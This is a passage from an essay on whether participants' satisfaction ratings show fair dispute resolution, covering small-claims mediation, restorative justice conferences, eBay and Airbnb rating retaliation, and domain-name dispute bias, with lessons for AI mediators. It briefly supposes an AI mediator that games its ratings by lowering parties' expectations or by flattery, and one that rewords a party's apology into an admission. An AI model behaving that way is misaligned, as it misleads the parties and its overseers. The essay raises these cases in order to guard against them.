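Adjusting satisfaction ratings for outcome can even reward bias, as *MetroCourt Project Final Report* (Hermann, LaFree and colleagues, 1993) suggests. It covers 323 cases decided by judges and 280 sent to volunteer mediators at a small claims court in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Claimants from ethnic minorities, most of them Hispanic, received less money than other claimants, and minority respondents paid more. The differences were larger in mediation than in court. Yet minority claimants were more likely than others to say they were satisfied with mediation, and minority women were the most satisfied.

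LaFree and Rack, in *The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes* (1996), examined how much of the gap came from the kinds of cases people brought. In mediations that ended in a payment, minority claimants received an average of 42% of what they had claimed, and non-Hispanic white claimants received 70%. Minority claimants were less often businesses collecting debts, which tend to recover more. After LaFree and Rack adjusted for such differences, the ethnic gap disappeared in court. In mediation, part of it remained, but only in cases with at least one white mediator. The size of the remaining gap is uncertain because the sample included only 48 minority claimants whose mediations ended in a payment.

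Suppose an operator adjusted these mediators' ratings for the amount of money each party received. If a claimant got 42% of her claim and was very satisfied, the adjustment would raise her mediator's score, because most people who get so little are less satisfied. The mediator would get credit because the claimant accepted a poor result without complaint. To avoid this, the operator needs evidence about outcomes that doesn't come from ratings, such as an independent review of a sample of cases.

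### Content with too little

In the model, a party who expects little is pleasantly surprised by almost any result. A buyer who assumes that marketplaces always side with sellers may give 5 out of 5 for a $10 voucher, even if the listing entitled her to the full $75. She also has no reason to mark the mediator down if she doesn't know that the seller admitted changing the page, or that she could have asked for a review. Shestowsky told the Pew Charitable Trusts about a court that required litigants to try online dispute resolution before trial. Many came to trial without having tried it, and a survey found that many litigants had never heard of the online option, so they could not complain about missing it.

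A party who is satisfied with a poor settlement may, however, have reasons other than low expectations. One Hispanic woman in the Albuquerque study, who owned a jewellery business, had sued a white businessman for the cost of a silver belt buckle he had damaged. She settled for something other than money. She told the researchers, "I was not happy with it," and said she had not felt comfortable confronting him, yet she described herself as "very satisfied" with the outcome. She may have given up money she was owed because the meeting intimidated her, or she may have cared more about ending the quarrel. LaFree and Rack found some support for both explanations in the wider data. Minority claimants settled for something other than money about twice as often as white claimants, and were more satisfied when they did. But they also dropped their claims nearly three times as often, and respondents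 made fewer concessions to them.

A mediator can influence expectations as well as results. If an AI mediator tells both parties at the start that cases like theirs usually fail, a mediocre settlement may pleasantly surprise them both, and training on their ratings could reinforce the habit of lowering expectations, much as it could reinforce flattery. The operator can guard against this by asking both parties what result they expect, and why, before the mediator speaks to them. A later rating of 5 means more from someone who had read the listing and expected a full refund than from someone who had not read it and expected nothing.

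## How restorative justice hears those harmed and those responsible

Restorative justice programmes regularly bring together people on opposite sides of a crime, and researchers have collected ratings from both. They have most carefully tested the restorative justice conference, a planned meeting in which a trained facilitator helps the offender, the victim and their families or friends decide how the offender should repair the harm. *Restorative Justice Conferencing (RJC) Using Face-to-Face Meetings of Offenders and Victims* (Strang, Sherman and colleagues, 2013) describes the procedure in detail and reviews ten trials of it. Both sides receive the same respect but have very different tasks, which is fair mainly because the offender has already accepted some responsibility.

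### From referral to follow-up

If a young man burgles a flat while the tenant is at work, the police, a court or a prison may refer the case to a facilitator, or either party may ask for a meeting. The meeting can replace a prosecution, or take place between a guilty plea and the sentence, during probation or during a prison term. The authorities give the facilitator the relevant facts, so she knows the official version of the burglary before she hears the parties' accounts.

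The burglar then has to accept some responsibility for what happened. The Council of Europe's *Commentary to Recommendation CM/Rec (2018) XX of the Committee of Ministers* (2018), a draft explanation of the recommendation on restorative justice, gives two reasons. If the parties dispute the main facts, they are less likely to reach an agreement, and the process is more likely to harm the victim again. The burglar can accept responsibility without admitting to anything that would make him legally liable, and nobody should use what he says in the meeting against him if the case goes back to court.

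Next, the facilitator speaks alone with the victim and with the person responsible. She explains how the meeting works, what could follow from it and how to complain, and tells them that they can refuse or withdraw at any time. She treats them the same at this stage, except that she schedules the meeting at the victim's convenience.

The meeting lasts from one to three hours, sometimes longer. Everyone sits in a circle in a private room, and the facilitator introduces them by their connection to the crime. The facilitator asks the burglar to describe what he did. The tenant and anyone else affected then describe the harm. After they have finished, the facilitator asks everyone, including the burglar, how he might repair it. Both parties speak, but only the burglar has to account for his conduct. The tenant's description of the harm also largely determines what needs repairing.

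Both parties must consent to the agreement, although in the procedure that Strang and colleagues describe, only the offender signs it. The Council of Europe recommends that the terms come from the parties' own ideas as far as possible. A facilitator should intervene only if the parties ask her to, or if a term is clearly disproportionate, unrealistic or unfair, and she should explain and record her reasons. For example, she should object if the burglar, out of shame, agreed to clean the tenant's windows every week for ten years. An AI mediator needs a similar check, because agreement from someone who is frightened, ashamed or desperate to finish is weak evidence that the terms are fair.

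Afterwards, the facilitator files the agreement with a court, the police or another body that can encourage the offender to comply. If the result will affect a judge's decision, the facilitator reports the steps taken and the outcome, but leaves out what the parties said and any opinion of how they behaved. This lets people speak more freely than they would in court. A seller lacks this protection if a marketplace keeps the whole conversation with its AI mediator and lets staff read it before deciding whether to suspend the seller.

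Whether the offender keeps his promises also affects how the victim feels. In *The Effectiveness of Restorative Justice Practices*, the Department of Justice Canada cites an evaluation of family group conferences in New Zealand, in which dissatisfied victims most often complained that they had not received the restitution they were due. A rating collected at the end of the meeting is too early to reflect this, so an operator should ask victims again after the payment deadline.

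### How facilitators steer the conversation

The Council of Europe says facilitators should not only be impartial but also avoid dominating the process, which recordings suggest is difficult. *The facilitator's role in shaping the restorative justice narrative* (Langford, 2025), an article on an Irish restorative justice website, describes a close analysis of four meetings recorded in the United Kingdom. The facilitators asked offenders more questions than they asked victims, and judged whether the answers were adequate. When they found an answer inadequate, they often followed it with a closed question that contained an assertion, which made it hard for the offender to do anything but agree. Victims mostly got open questions and could answer at length.

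Victims also faced some of this pressure. When one tried to play down the effects of the offence, the facilitator challenged them and encouraged a more serious version. Langford suggests this may have helped the offender understand the harm. But the facilitator also overrode the victim's own account of how much the crime had hurt.

Four meetings are too few to show how common this is, and asking the offender more questions isn't unfair in itself, since he has more to explain. The form of the questions is more troubling. "What were you thinking at the time?" lets an offender say something unexpected, while "You knew someone lived there, didn't you?" prompts him to confirm what the facilitator already believes. The same concern seems to arise in New Zealand. According to TheLawyerMag's *Over 80 percent pleased with restorative justice conferences*, a survey of 334 people who took part in conferences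 there in 2024 found high satisfaction, but its report recommended better training because of rising concerns about facilitators' control and effectiveness.

A facilitator can also steer people by restating what they have said. Langford, Birkbeck and Smith, in *'So, your words weren't twisted were they?'*, studied such restatements in a meeting between probation staff and an offender. Some showed that the staff were listening, and others served to change how the offender thought. In her article, Langford explains that the staff's small changes in wording moved the offender towards acknowledging responsibility, and that he presumably accepted the changes more readily because they were subtle. She suggests that facilitators consider this technique because it is less intrusive than a challenging question.

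That may be good advice when the offender has admitted the offence. It would be dangerous in an ordinary dispute, because a party who doesn't notice a change can't correct it. Suppose the seller of the basketball jersey writes, "I'm sorry you were disappointed," and an AI mediator tells the buyer, "The seller is sorry for sending the wrong jersey." The seller now appears to have admitted the fact in dispute. Language models constantly restate people's words, and one instructed to encourage accountability could make this mistake in thousands of cases. An operator can look for it by comparing each restatement with the original message and counting the leading questions each side receives. Letting the seller check the wording first, as parties do with summaries in the American Arbitration Association's system, would also catch it.

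### What the two sides report

In Department of Justice Canada's *The Effectiveness of Restorative Justice Practices*, Latimer, Dowden and Muise combined 22 studies of 35 programmes, most of them for young male offenders. Eight programmes used conferences, and the other 27 used victim-offender mediation. Every study had a comparison group, usually people whose cases went through the ordinary justice system or who had declined to take part.

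Thirteen of the programmes measured victim satisfaction. The average effect was +0.19, where zero means no difference and a positive number favours restorative justice, and twelve of the thirteen results were positive. Thirteen programmes also measured offender satisfaction, and the average effect was +0.10, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded one study with a sample of seven and an extreme result of −0.71, the average rose to +0.17 and became significant. They called this effect moderate to weak.

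One tiny study could do this because the average gave every programme equal weight, regardless of size. The same programme also produced the only negative result for victims, −0.19. Without it, the average effect is about +0.22 for victims and +0.17 for offenders. Both sides seem to prefer restorative justice to the alternatives, victims perhaps slightly more strongly.

The larger problem is that people choose restorative justice, and those who agree to it may be more cooperative to begin with and would perhaps have been more satisfied with any process. The Department of Justice Canada illustrates this with a police programme in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, where 20% of offenders who took part reoffended, compared with 48% of those who refused. In a comparison group, which nobody had sorted by willingness, the rate was 35%. A group with equal numbers of participants and refusers would have had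 a rate of 34%, almost the same as the comparison group. The programme may therefore have separated offenders who were already less likely to reoffend from the rest, without affecting reoffending in either group.

Strang and colleagues dealt with this by including only trials in which both victim and offender had agreed to meet before the researchers randomly chose who would have a conference. The ten trials covered 1,879 offenders and 734 interviewed victims. Seven were in the United Kingdom, where a team led by the criminologist Joanna Shapland evaluated conferences for robbery and burglary in London, assault in the Thames Valley, and violent and property crime in Northumbria. The others were in Canberra, where conferences replaced prosecution, and Indianapolis, where the comparison group went to other programmes that also kept young offenders out of court.

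| Victims' answers | Assigned to a conference | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra: satisfied with how the case was handled | 60% | 46% |
| United Kingdom: satisfied with what the justice system did | 72% | 60% |
| United Kingdom: thought the process was fair | 73% | 61% |
| Indianapolis: satisfied with how the case was handled | 92% | 68% |

Almost 90% of the Canberra victims wanted an apology. Of those assigned to conferences, 72% received one, compared with 19% of those assigned to court. Money doesn't explain the higher satisfaction, because few victims got any. Of those who wanted money, 16% in the conference group and 12% in the court group received it.

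In the London burglary trial, 96% of the victims in the conference group received an apology, but only 57% thought it was sincere. An AI mediator could write a graceful apology for the seller to send, and it would appear on a dashboard as a success. But the buyer might value it less than a clumsy apology the seller had written himself.

In the review, researchers asked victims how they felt but judged the effect on offenders by counting convictions (arrests in Indianapolis) over the next two years. Offenders assigned to conferences had somewhat fewer, which is a good reason to hold conferences but doesn't show whether the offenders felt listened to. The older Canadian figures are more useful for learning what offenders thought. More recently, Rehman's *research shows modest advantages for restorative justice* summarised a meta-analysis of 27 studies that found greater satisfaction among both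 victims and offenders, though Rehman described the overall evidence as limited.

### How far to trust the victims' ratings

The trials give weaker evidence about victims than about offenders. Researchers randomly assigned offenders or whole cases, not individual victims. Some crimes had several victims and others had no identifiable victim, so the two groups of victims were not comparable in the way the two groups of offenders were. Strang and colleagues consider the trials only "quasi-experimental" for victims.

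Many victims also gave no interview. In Canberra, researchers interviewed a victim in 84% to 92% of the cases where they could contact one. In London, the rates were 59% for the conference group and 42% for the comparison group. The difference in satisfaction between the London groups would disappear if about 81% of the missing comparison victims were satisfied, compared with 60% of those interviewed. This assumes that satisfaction rates in London matched those for the United Kingdom as a whole, and that conference victims who gave no interview were as satisfied as those who did. Such a high rate among the missing victims seems unlikely, though people who are content may have less to say to an interviewer. The Canberra result is more reliable because so few victims were missing.

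Disappointment probably affected both groups. Some victims expected a conference that never took place, because the offender failed to cooperate or the facilitator failed to organise it. Strang and colleagues kept these victims in the conference group to measure the effect of a policy of offering conferences, and report that they were among the most dissatisfied. In Canberra, about 72% of the offenders assigned to conferences attended one. If the same share of victims attended, and 70% of those were satisfied, then a rough estimate is that only about a third of the victims whose conferences never took place were satisfied. This is lower than the 46% among victims assigned to court, who had no reason to expect a conference by the time their cases were heard.

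But those victims had also agreed to meet the offender, and then learned that they would not. If this disappointed them, their lower ratings partly reflect that disappointment, and the trials overstate the benefit of conferences over ordinary justice. An AI mediator that promises a joint conversation or a review by a human should be sure that it can deliver, since a broken promise may leave people less satisfied than no promise.

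Two of the reviewers, Strang and Sherman, also directed the operation of the seven British trials, and they and a third reviewer ran and analysed the two in Canberra. Their involvement is a reason for some caution about the victim results, although Shapland's team independently collected and analysed the British data and found results in the same direction.

### Do programmes serve offenders first?

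Critics have long suspected that restorative justice uses victims to reform offenders. The Council of Europe's draft commentary supports part of this criticism, citing evidence that countries have mostly developed restorative justice around one party, usually the offender. Governments have a reason to focus on offenders. In the British trials, each pound spent on conferences saved about eight pounds in the cost of crime, and a government that pays for conferences to prevent crime will tend to offer them where they might change an offender. Research often has the same focus. *The effect of restorative justice interventions for children and young people* (Skinner, Jolliffe and colleagues, 2025), for example, focuses on whether the programmes reduce offending. In a small example of the problem, Langford's facilitator encouraged a victim to describe more harm, although the more serious version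 was useful mainly for educating the offender.

One approach is to put the victim first by law. The European Union's *Directive 2012/29/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) allows restorative justice services only if they are in the victim's interest and the offender has acknowledged the basic facts. The Council of Europe objects that the directive protects victims at the expense of safeguards for offenders. It wants referral to these services and their delivery to focus equally on victims and offenders, though it adds that the two need not benefit equally.

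The ratings support this reply for the people who take part, since victims seem to be at least as satisfied as offenders. But they don't address the criticism about who gets the chance to take part. A victim whose offender was never a promising candidate for reform may never hear that conferences exist, and no satisfaction survey will include her. To find out whether a programme favours one side, its managers would need to compare how often they offer a meeting at the victim's request and at the offender's, and how often each kind of request leads to a meeting.

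### When the respondent denies responsibility

In a conference, the facilitator can reasonably ask the offender, "What did you do, and who has it affected?" because he has already accepted some responsibility. If an AI mediator asks this of a seller who insists that the listing never named Bryant, it has taken the buyer's side before hearing the evidence. Pressing the seller for a fuller answer would make matters worse by treating his denial as a failure to be accountable, when it may be true.

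The satisfaction figures don't apply to a disputed complaint either, because everyone in the ten trials had agreed to meet and the offenders had accepted responsibility for their crimes. A respondent who denies the complaint wants to be heard for a different reason, to change the mediator's mind about what happened. The complainant may also want something no fair process can promise at this stage, such as an apology for an act the respondent may not have committed.

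Even an apparent admission needs care, because an innocent person may accept responsibility to avoid a trial. The Council of Europe says that nobody should be induced by unfair means to take part, and that taking part should not count as an admission of guilt in later proceedings. A marketplace seller may likewise apologise because he fears losing his account. If the platform later treats every apology as proof of fault, honest sellers will learn not to apologise, and buyers will no longer receive the apologies that victims in Canberra most often wanted from the process.

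Several parts of the restorative conference suit a contested case. An AI mediator can prepare each side separately, obtain real consent, let both speak without interruption, and refuse to write down a grossly unfair settlement even if both accept it. But it should ask both sides the same open questions about the disputed facts, and leave repair until it knows what harm, if any, needs repairing. When one party may be in danger from the other, as in partner violence, it should not bring them together without a human's assessment.

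In many disputes, a party admits part of the complaint and denies the rest. The seller may agree that he ignored the buyer's messages for nine days but deny that he misdescribed the jersey. The mediator can then ask him how the delay affected the buyer and what he could do about it, and separately ask both of them for saved copies of the listing. An apology for the delay should not influence the mediator's view of what the listing said.

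## How online platforms collect feedback from both sides, and how retaliation distorts it

By the mid-2010s, eBay's users were raising more than 60 million disputes a year, so the company had to handle nearly all of them with software. Rule, who joined eBay in 2003 as its first full-time employee devoted to dispute resolution, describes how it did so in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (2017). About 1% of purchases went wrong, and the average dispute was over about $100. By 2014, eBay was handling over 90% of its disputes without human intervention, according to Colorado Lawyer's *Embracing the Inevitable* (2024).

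### From complaint to decision

An eBay buyer who received the wrong jersey first answered questions about what had gone wrong. The software turned her answers into a first message to the seller, and the two tried to negotiate a solution on the site. If they failed, eBay or its payment company, PayPal, decided the case. Either party could move the dispute to the next stage without the other's consent. The designers rejected a system that only mediated, because a seller who already had the money could refuse to agree.

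Buyers on eBay had to choose their opening message from a form, because eBay had found from its records that this message set the tone for the exchange and that buyers were often angry. Sellers could reply in their own words, since they wanted to avoid a bad rating and so were likely to be polite. This may well have produced more settlements, but it let sellers explain themselves more freely than buyers. A buyer whose complaint didn't fit the form had to start with a poor version of it.

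eBay was lenient with buyers accused of not paying. A buyer had seven days to respond, after which the seller could end the discussion and give the buyer a "strike". Buyers who collected too many strikes in a short time lost their accounts. A buyer could appeal by explaining why the strike was a mistake, and the software automatically granted every first appeal, although buyers did not know this. Only second appeals went to a person. Since 98% of appeals concerned a first strike, millions of cases produced only a few thousand manual reviews a year. eBay could safely grant every first appeal because a single strike did little harm and a habitual non-payer would soon collect another, but the same policy would be reckless if the first offence were serious.

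Some sellers also exploited the system. To recover their fees, they completed a sale and then told eBay that the buyer had cancelled. eBay stopped this by asking the buyer to confirm the cancellation.

### What buyers did after winning or losing

eBay also surveyed its users, and found, as other organisations have, that winners were satisfied and losers were not. Rule (2013), in *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress*, adds that the company could easily raise its scores by paying more claims, and that the gains would disappear if the payments stopped. Some users said they would never return and were back two days later, buying more than before.

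His team therefore looked at what buyers did. For several hundred thousand accounts, they divided each buyer's spending in the three months after a given month by her spending in the three months before it. The ratio was about 108% for buyers who had filed no dispute that month and 114% for those who had. Buyers who reached an agreement with the seller had the highest ratio, about 117%, compared with 114% for those who won outright. Even buyers who lost increased their spending more than buyers who had never filed. Only buyers whose disputes lasted more than six weeks, under 1% of accounts, had a lower ratio than buyers without a dispute.

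Rule concludes that a working dispute process builds trust. That is plausible, but disputes did not occur at random. A buyer who has just started shopping more is more likely to encounter a bad purchase, and her spending might have kept growing without a dispute. Easy disputes probably end in agreement more often than hard ones. A buyer may also return to a dominant marketplace because it has the goods she wants, whatever she thinks of its decisions. The analysis omits sellers, so it can't show whether they thought the process was fair.

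### Waiting to rate second

Buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other as well as eBay's service. Each could give the other a positive, neutral or negative rating, which appeared on the site immediately. This let a seller wait for the buyer's rating and, if it was negative, give the buyer a negative rating in return.

*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. Roughly 70% of buyers and 70% of sellers left ratings. If they had decided independently, both would have rated in about 49% of transactions, but both did so in 64%. Some of this excess was harmless, since sellers often promised a good rating in return for one, which put successful sales on record. But when both ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn, the seller had rated second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who gave a negative rating typically did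 so within a day of receiving a negative one, but about three days after receiving a positive one.

A bad sale can leave both people unhappy. *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* (Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, 2018) provides a better test, using sales of electronics. Among transactions in which the buyer left a negative or neutral rating, sellers who had rated first gave the buyer a negative or neutral rating in 8% of cases. When the buyer had rated first, sellers did so in 37% of cases and left no rating in 58%. The sellers who waited may have had worse transactions, but this is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

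The threat of retaliation can silence a buyer even if sellers rarely carry it out. Suppose a bad rating would cost her $10, perhaps because she also sells things, and she values warning other buyers at $2. With a 37% chance of retaliation, the warning has an expected cost of $3.70, so she says nothing. Bolton and colleagues found retaliation in less than 1.2% of the cases where both sides left ratings. But they cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of eBay transactions, while only 1.4% of buyers' ratings in their American sample were not positive.

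Other buyers lied in their public ratings. In 2007, eBay added detailed ratings that only buyers could give and that sellers saw only as averages. Bolton and colleagues compared these with the public ratings that the same buyers gave for the same sales. About 15% of buyers whose detailed ratings averaged 1 out of 5 gave the seller a positive public rating, as did 30% of those whose detailed ratings averaged 2. Buyers had good reason to lie, because when their detailed ratings averaged 1, sellers retaliated 47% of the time if the public rating was negative and 0.4% of the time if it was positive.

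### Blind and one-sided ratings in the laboratory

Before eBay chose the detailed ratings, Bolton and colleagues tested two possible remedies on 192 students in Cologne. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for an item, and the seller collected the winning bid before choosing the item's quality, from 0% (delivering nothing) to 100%. Buyer and seller could then pay a small fee to rate each other. The buyer's payment was automatic, so sellers never had a legitimate complaint, and any negative rating they gave was retaliation.

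One group used an open system like eBay's, in which a trader could wait and respond to the other's rating. A second group used blind ratings, which stayed hidden until both traders had decided. A third kept the open ratings but let the buyer add a separate score that the seller could not see.

| Result | Open | Blind | Open, plus buyer's hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | about 80% | 68% | 77% |
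| Sellers who left a rating | about 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a rating total of 10 | about 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Gain in market efficiency over the open system | – | 16% | 27% |

The rating total is the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, and high quality means at least 90%. Both alternatives made buyers more critical of mediocre goods, so a good reputation became better evidence of a good seller. Efficiency is the share of possible gains from trade that the group achieved. The 16% increase in efficiency under blind ratings could easily have been due to chance, while the 27% increase was statistically significant. But many people stopped rating under the blind system once they could no longer use a good rating to encourage one in return.

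The experiment probably favours the one-sided remedy because buyers could not misbehave, so the market lost nothing when sellers had no equivalent way to report them.

### eBay silences its sellers

The detailed ratings did not end retaliation in the public ones, and from May 2008 eBay allowed sellers to leave buyers only a positive rating or none. eBay explained that fear of retaliation made some buyers reluctant to hold sellers accountable. eBay said in its announcement that sellers retaliated eight times more often than buyers did (quoted in Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, 2016).

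Klein and colleagues found that once buyers could speak freely, they left more negative ratings at first, for sales made before the change. Hui and colleagues report that negative ratings then fell by 50%, low detailed ratings by 19% and disputes by 17%. The fall in disputes suggests that buyers had less to complain about.

The two teams disagree about why. Klein and colleagues followed about 15,000 users and found that sellers' average detailed rating rose by 0.06 from about 4.71 out of 5 before the change. Sellers who started below 4.75 improved by 0.09 and the others by 0.03, although some of this difference may be chance, since sellers who have had an unusually bad year tend to improve anyway. Sellers did not leave the site at a higher rate, so the team concluded that sellers had started treating buyers better. Hui and colleagues attribute between 49% and 77% of the improvement to bad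 sellers losing business or leaving. They object that the sellers in Klein's study had already survived on eBay for a year, and that a bad seller can lose business without leaving. When they applied their own method to Klein's data, they still attributed about half the improvement to the same cause. Both explanations are probably partly right. Neither study had a comparison group of sellers unaffected by the change, so other changes at eBay may have contributed.

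The new rule also raised the share of sales in which sellers rated buyers from 70% to 78%, and lowered the share in which buyers rated sellers from 68% to 62%. Sellers' ratings became almost uninformative because they could only be positive, so a seller whose customer had lied about a parcel could no longer use a rating to warn others. eBay could tolerate this loss because buyers pay before sellers ship, which gives sellers more opportunities to cheat.

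Buyers can also use ratings as threats, and in 2005 car dealers complained that customers were demanding something extra in return for not leaving bad ones. eBay set up a review of disputed ratings, partly modelled on the system for domain-name disputes. For $130, a seller could ask an outside reviewer to check a rating for problems such as a clear factual error or attempted extortion. A successful challenge removed the rating from the seller's total but left the comment visible with a note, so a seller who challenged every criticism would leave a visible record of it. An AI mediator's operator could likewise exclude a suspect rating from the average but keep a record of it.

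### Revealing both ratings at once

Airbnb kept two-way ratings but hid them temporarily. Previously, each review appeared as soon as the guest or host submitted it. From July 2014, according to *More Reviews May Not Help* (2021), each had 14 days after checkout to write a review, and Airbnb published nothing until both had submitted one or the time had run out. A host could no longer read a guest's criticism before reviewing that guest.

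Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2018), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, tested this in a large experiment on Airbnb, comparing hidden reviews with reviews that appeared immediately. Hiding reviews reduced retaliation and mutual praise, and ratings fell. It also increased the total number of reviews, whereas blind ratings in the Cologne laboratory had reduced participation. The researchers attribute the increase to curiosity about the other person's review, which people could see sooner by writing their own, to a wish to make their own review visible, or to both. The experiment is the best evidence for simultaneous reveal because it was a controlled comparison of real guests and hosts.

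The benefit can disappear if people can bargain over their ratings afterwards. eBay once let a buyer and seller withdraw their ratings if both agreed. This gave a seller a reason to leave an undeserved negative rating, because he could offer to withdraw it if the buyer withdrew hers. *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2015) found that allowing withdrawal during dispute resolution distorted ratings and reduced trust in laboratory markets. A later experiment, *Fixing Feedback Revision Rules in Online Markets* (Bolton, Breuer and colleagues), found less gaming when each person could withdraw a rating without the other's consent. The seller then has nothing to gain from an undeserved negative rating, since the buyer's withdrawal doesn't depend on his.

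### Ratings of the mediator

When parties rate an AI mediator, a low score doesn't damage the other party's reputation, so retaliation should be weaker than on eBay. It can still occur if the mediator or the company that runs it sees the scores. A seller who depends on a marketplace for his income may hesitate to criticise its mediator, particularly if the same system will handle his next dispute. Seeing the other side's score may also change the score a party gives. If the buyer gives the mediator 5 out of 5, the seller may conclude that he conceded too much.

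An operator should ask both sides for ratings, hide each party's answer from the other, and keep individual scores from the mediator while it is still handling either party's cases. If the operator published the average for a single dispute, a seller could use the score he gave to work out the buyer's. eBay showed a seller's detailed ratings only after at least ten had arrived. Even with secret ratings, a party can exaggerate to influence the combined score, and how much this works depends on how the ratings are combined.

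An operator should also ask the buyer and the seller for feedback at the same stage of the case. If the buyer answers before the decision and the seller answers after losing, the difference between their scores will partly reflect the result. The operator can ask both about their treatment before they know the outcome, and again afterwards.

### People who do not answer

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a public tribunal that works mainly online, hears small claims and condominium disputes, among others. Its process resembles eBay's. The parties try to negotiate, a case manager may help them, and a tribunal member decides if they can't agree. The tribunal surveys participants about its service, so the parties have little reason to fear each other's ratings. But a respondent who ignores a claim can lose by default and is unlikely to answer a survey about it, so a survey of such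 a tribunal can easily miss many of the people who lost.

Suppose a tribunal of this kind closes 1,000 disputes and invites everyone to rate it. The numbers are invented:

| | Invited | Answered | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants, who brought the claims | 1,000 | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Respondents | 1,000 | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Everyone | 2,000 | 500 | 360 (72%) |

The overall figure of 72% mostly reflects the applicants' opinion. Giving the two sides equal weight produces 60%, but that still assumes that the 900 silent respondents resemble the 100 who answered. The share of satisfied respondents could be anywhere from 4%, if all the silent ones were dissatisfied, to 94%, if they were all satisfied. For applicants, the range is 32% to 92%. The extremes are implausible, but a reader who sees only the 72% can't tell how much it depends on assumptions about the people who didn't answer.

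People who stay silent often differ from those who answer. *More Reviews May Not Help* describes an experiment in which Airbnb offered some guests a coupon for reviewing places that had no reviews yet. The extra reviews were more negative on average than the ones guests wrote without a coupon. An operator could offer a small payment to a random sample of people who ignored the first request, and compare their ratings with those from people who answered it. It should pay both sides the same amount, whatever rating they give.

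Published results should list how many people on each side received the survey and how many answered, with separate figures for winners, losers and those who settled. A tribunal or platform knows the result of every case, so it can calculate the response rate among losers even if none of them replies.

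## What happens when one side chooses the decision-maker

A party gives an arbitrator or mediator feedback by deciding whether to use them again. An arbitrator who is paid only if the parties approve her appointment has a reason to please whoever approves it. Nobody has to ask her for favours, because she can see which of her colleagues get work. This feedback probably influences her more than a satisfaction rating would, because her income depends on it.

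### Trademark owners and their choice of provider

Disputes over internet domain names are a clear example because only one side chooses the organisation that appoints the decision-maker. If someone registers a web address that resembles a company's trademark, the company can file a complaint under a procedure adopted in 1999 by ICANN, the body that oversees internet names. The company picks one of several approved providers to handle the case and usually pays the fee. The provider appoints a single panellist unless either party asks for a panel of three, in which case both parties can suggest candidates. The panel can cancel the registration or transfer the address to the company.

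The choice of arbitrator can decide a case. Mueller's *Rough Justice* describes a dispute between a car dealer called Quirk and an angry customer, who registered eight web addresses such as quirkautos.com and used them to criticise the business. Quirk filed three complaints with the National Arbitration Forum (NAF), an American provider, and a different arbitrator heard each one. Two found that the customer had acted in bad faith and transferred the addresses. The third ruled that his criticism was protected speech.

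Mueller also compared the three main providers during the procedure's first year:

| Provider | Share of all cases | Complainants who lost | Fee for one address | Average time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIPO | 61% | 18% | $1,000 | 45 days |
| NAF | 31% | 19% | $750 | 37 days |
| eResolution | 7% | 49% | $750 | 55 days |

eResolution, a Canadian provider, charged no more than its rivals but attracted few complainants. Its slowness may have put some of them off, but Mueller found that its decisions predicted its small share more strongly than its speed did. The choice between WIPO and NAF, which had similar records, depended mainly on where the complainant was based. The loss rate for eResolution comes from only 49 decisions, so it could easily be off by ten points, but it would still be far above the others. eResolution closed in December 2001.

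Later researchers disagreed about how much complainants cared about winning versus speed. Kesan and Gallo (2005), in *The Market for Private Dispute Resolution Services*, found that speed mattered at least as much as bias. Klerman (2016), in *Forum Selling and Domain-Name Disputes*, argued that the system rewards bias and found that complainants chose providers for their decisions, not their speed. Even if both motives matter, a provider that rules for registrants more often than its competitors do can expect to lose business.

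### One panellist or three

In *ICANN domain name dispute process appears biased* (2001), the legal scholar Michael Geist also looked for bias within the providers, reviewing all 3,094 decisions up to July 2001. Complainants won 83% of cases decided by a single panellist, whom the provider chose, and 60% of cases decided by three. Six people decided 512 of NAF's 966 single-panellist cases, and complainants won 94% of those 512.

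M. Scott Donahey and colleagues replied that the important difference was between contested cases and defaults, in which the registrant never responds. Complainants almost always win defaults. If most defaults go to single panellists, complainants will win more often before single panellists even if every panellist is impartial.

*Domain Dispute Bias Goes From Bad to Worse* (Geist, 2002) therefore separated contested cases from defaults in a larger set of 4,332 decisions. In contested cases, complainants won 68% of the time with one panellist and 46% with three. This 22-point gap was almost the same as the original 23-point gap, so defaults did not explain the difference.

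But contested cases also differ in strength. Suppose every panel, whatever its size, sides with the complainant in 80% of strong cases and 40% of doubtful ones. If 70% of the single-panellist cases are strong, complainants will win 68% of them (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40%). If only 15% of the three-panellist cases are strong, complainants will win 46% of them, which reproduces Geist's figures without any bias.

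The proportions are invented, and the real difference in the strength of the cases may be smaller, but some difference is likely. A registrant who asks for three panellists has to share the cost, and Mueller mentions one who spent over $1,000 defending magic.com this way. People with a hopeless defence have little reason to spend that much, so the gap between panels of different sizes is weak evidence of bias.

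In Geist's contested cases, complainants won 70% at WIPO, 69% at NAF and 50% at eResolution. This gap is harder to explain by the strength of the cases, because registrants have no say in the choice of provider. If complainants with doubtful cases were avoiding eResolution, its cases would have been stronger than average, and the difference in how the providers judged similar cases would have been even larger than the gap in win rates.

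NAF continued to rely on a few panellists. *Study on NAF Domain Name Dispute Resolution Finds Disproportionate Panelist Allocation* (Geist, 2010) reports that an updated study by Zak Muscovitch found one person had handled nearly 10% of almost 10,000 NAF cases. Domain Name Wire's *WIPO panelist selection numbers are very different from National Arbitration Forum* quotes NAF's explanation that some panellists are far more available than others and some refuse most cases. The same article quotes a statement that WIPO's busiest panellists transferred addresses about as often as the average panellist. Availability could well explain why a few people handle most of the cases, but not why those people rule for complainants so often, unless they also receive the easiest cases.

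### Tracking lawyers across 90,153 cases

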